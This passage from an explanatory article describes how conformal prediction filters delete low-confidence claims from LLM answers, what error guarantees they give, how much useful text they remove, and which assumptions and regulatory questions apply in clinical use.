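3. For each answer, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Call this value r. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible r.
4. Sort the n values of r and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the target error rate, and the brackets mean "round up".
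5. From then on, delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the cut-off, and join the remaining claims into a text.

The invented answer below shows the last step with a cut-off of 0.70. The US label for hydroxyzine rules out its use in early pregnancy, so the third claim is false.

| Claim | True? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. | Yes | 0.97 | Kept |
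| It relieves itching. | Yes | 0.91 | Kept |
| It is safe in early pregnancy. | No | 0.62 | Deleted |
| It can cause drowsiness. | Yes | 0.55 | Deleted |

The filter has removed a dangerous false claim, but also a useful warning. If the model had given the false claim a confidence score of 0.95, the filter would have kept it.

With 99 calibration answers and a target of 10%, k is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 values. If a new answer comes from the same kind of case as the 99, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 values. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the software deletes every false claim in the new answer. There is a 10% chance that it ranks higher and at least one false claim gets through.

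The guarantee holds even if the scores are bad. With random scores, though, the cut-off would be so high that little text would remain. Better scores reduce the number of true claims that the software deletes. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 answer each question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained each claim.

A stricter target needs more labelled answers. The lowest error rate the method can guarantee with n answers is 1/(n + 1), so 99 answers allow 1% at best. To promise 1 in 100,000, a company would need 99,999 labelled answers, and the cut-off would be the highest of their values. A single false claim with a very high score would then raise the cut-off so far that the method would delete most of the text for every patient.

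That is fewer than the 300,000 summaries above because the promise is weaker. The 10% is an average over all the sets of calibration answers a builder might have drawn. With any one set of 99, the filter's true error rate will usually be between 5% and 17%. A hospital that needs 95% confidence in its own installation still has to test it separately.

### Error achieved and text lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google, and 50 mathematics problems. None of the tests was medical. In the biographies, the filter removed about half the claims, and the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%. That share rose by about 15 percentage points on the Google questions, where the filter removed a quarter of the claims, and by about as much in mathematics, where it removed a tenth.

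One of their examples shows that filtering can remove useful information even when everything left is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 produced an answer that listed four people with that name and noted that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only a blues singer. A doctor asking about possible causes of a fever could likewise get one true sentence about influenza, with no sign that the original answer had also included sepsis.

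Filtering deletes more text when the questions are medical. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) also set a target of 10% in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. Their filter kept 24% of the claims at first, and 39% after they improved the scores. A current model would probably make fewer false claims than the one they tested, so the filter would have less to delete.

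An adaptive version of the method relaxes the guarantee to keep more of the text. Each answer gets its own guarantee, which ranged from 50% to 85% in the medical examples. A 50% guarantee means the answer is as likely as not to contain a false claim, so it is useless as reassurance. The guarantees could still be useful for sorting, because a hospital could show answers rated above 80% and pass the rest to a person.

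A filter can also meet its target by deleting every claim in an answer, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Suppose it empties 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 contain an error. The overall error rate is the promised 10%, but a quarter of the remaining answers contain an error. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore reports how often the filter leaves any text and how accurate those answers are. A buyer should ask for both numbers, just as Amazon's near misses meant little without the share of prescriptions on which its software abstained.

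Some newer methods offer a different guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which includes tests on medical questions, can control the share of false claims among those the filter keeps. This allows longer answers, but at a 10% limit, an answer with 20 claims could contain two false ones and still comply. The share is also harder to control because deleting more text can raise it. If one of four claims is false and the filter deletes two true ones, the false share rises from 25% to 50%.

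*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) applies similar calibration to keeping a document's important content in its summary. This comes closer to addressing omissions, but someone first has to label what is important, and in a hospital record that depends on why the doctor is reading it.

### What the promise assumes

The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. It can fail if the hospital opens a children's ward, a new drug comes into use or the vendor updates the model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that the filter was fragile when the cases changed and when retrieval supplied distracting documents. A hospital would have to notice each important change and then label new answers.

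Narrow, repetitive tasks are therefore the most promising. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) applied the method to facts that GPT-4.1 extracted from 1,000 FDA drug labels. Drug labels have a standard layout, so next year's will probably look much like this year's, whereas doctors' notes vary far more.

The labels also have to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier fact-checking by paid online workers, so they decided to label everything themselves. If labellers overlook the highest-scoring false claim in an answer, the answer's r comes out too low, which can lower the cut-off and let through similar claims later. The software would still report a 10% error rate, because it relies entirely on the labels.

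A guarantee can also use a weaker definition of "true" than a reader expects. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if its agreement with a reference reaches a threshold that the builder sets. Lowering the threshold makes the guarantee easier to meet without improving the text.

Finally, the promised error rate is an average over all questions. Suppose nine in ten questions are routine and the rest concern pregnancy or failing kidneys. If the filter lets a false claim through in 5% of the routine answers and 55% of the others, the average is 10%. That meets the promised rate, even though more than half of the answers about the most vulnerable patients contain a false claim. Developers can calibrate the filter separately for such groups, but each group then needs its own labelled answers, and nobody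 can do this for every combination of illnesses and drugs.

Even with these conditions, conformal prediction has an advantage over a rate like the one Pieces advertised, because the builder has to choose the unit, the definition of an error and the set of labelled cases before the software can calculate a cut-off. Texas required Pieces to explain much the same things.

### What regulators ask for

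The Texas terms bind only Pieces. Singer and colleagues, who are lawyers, think the terms show what state enforcers may expect of any generative AI company under laws against deceptive business practices. They also suggest that buyers turn the terms into questions for vendors. A hospital could start by asking what counts as a severe error, how many summaries a person read in full, and how many errors the checking process missed in testing.

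The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software explains how the agency interprets the conditions. For example, the software must be for health professionals and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

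The last condition concerns how a professional can use the output, and the Act sets no error rate for it. A product could meet it by showing its sources clearly, even if its recommendations were often wrong. The condition relies on professionals reviewing the basis for a recommendation when they can, but in Chanda's experiment, physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. Software that fails the conditions may need FDA review as a device, and its maker may then have to provide evidence of how well it works.
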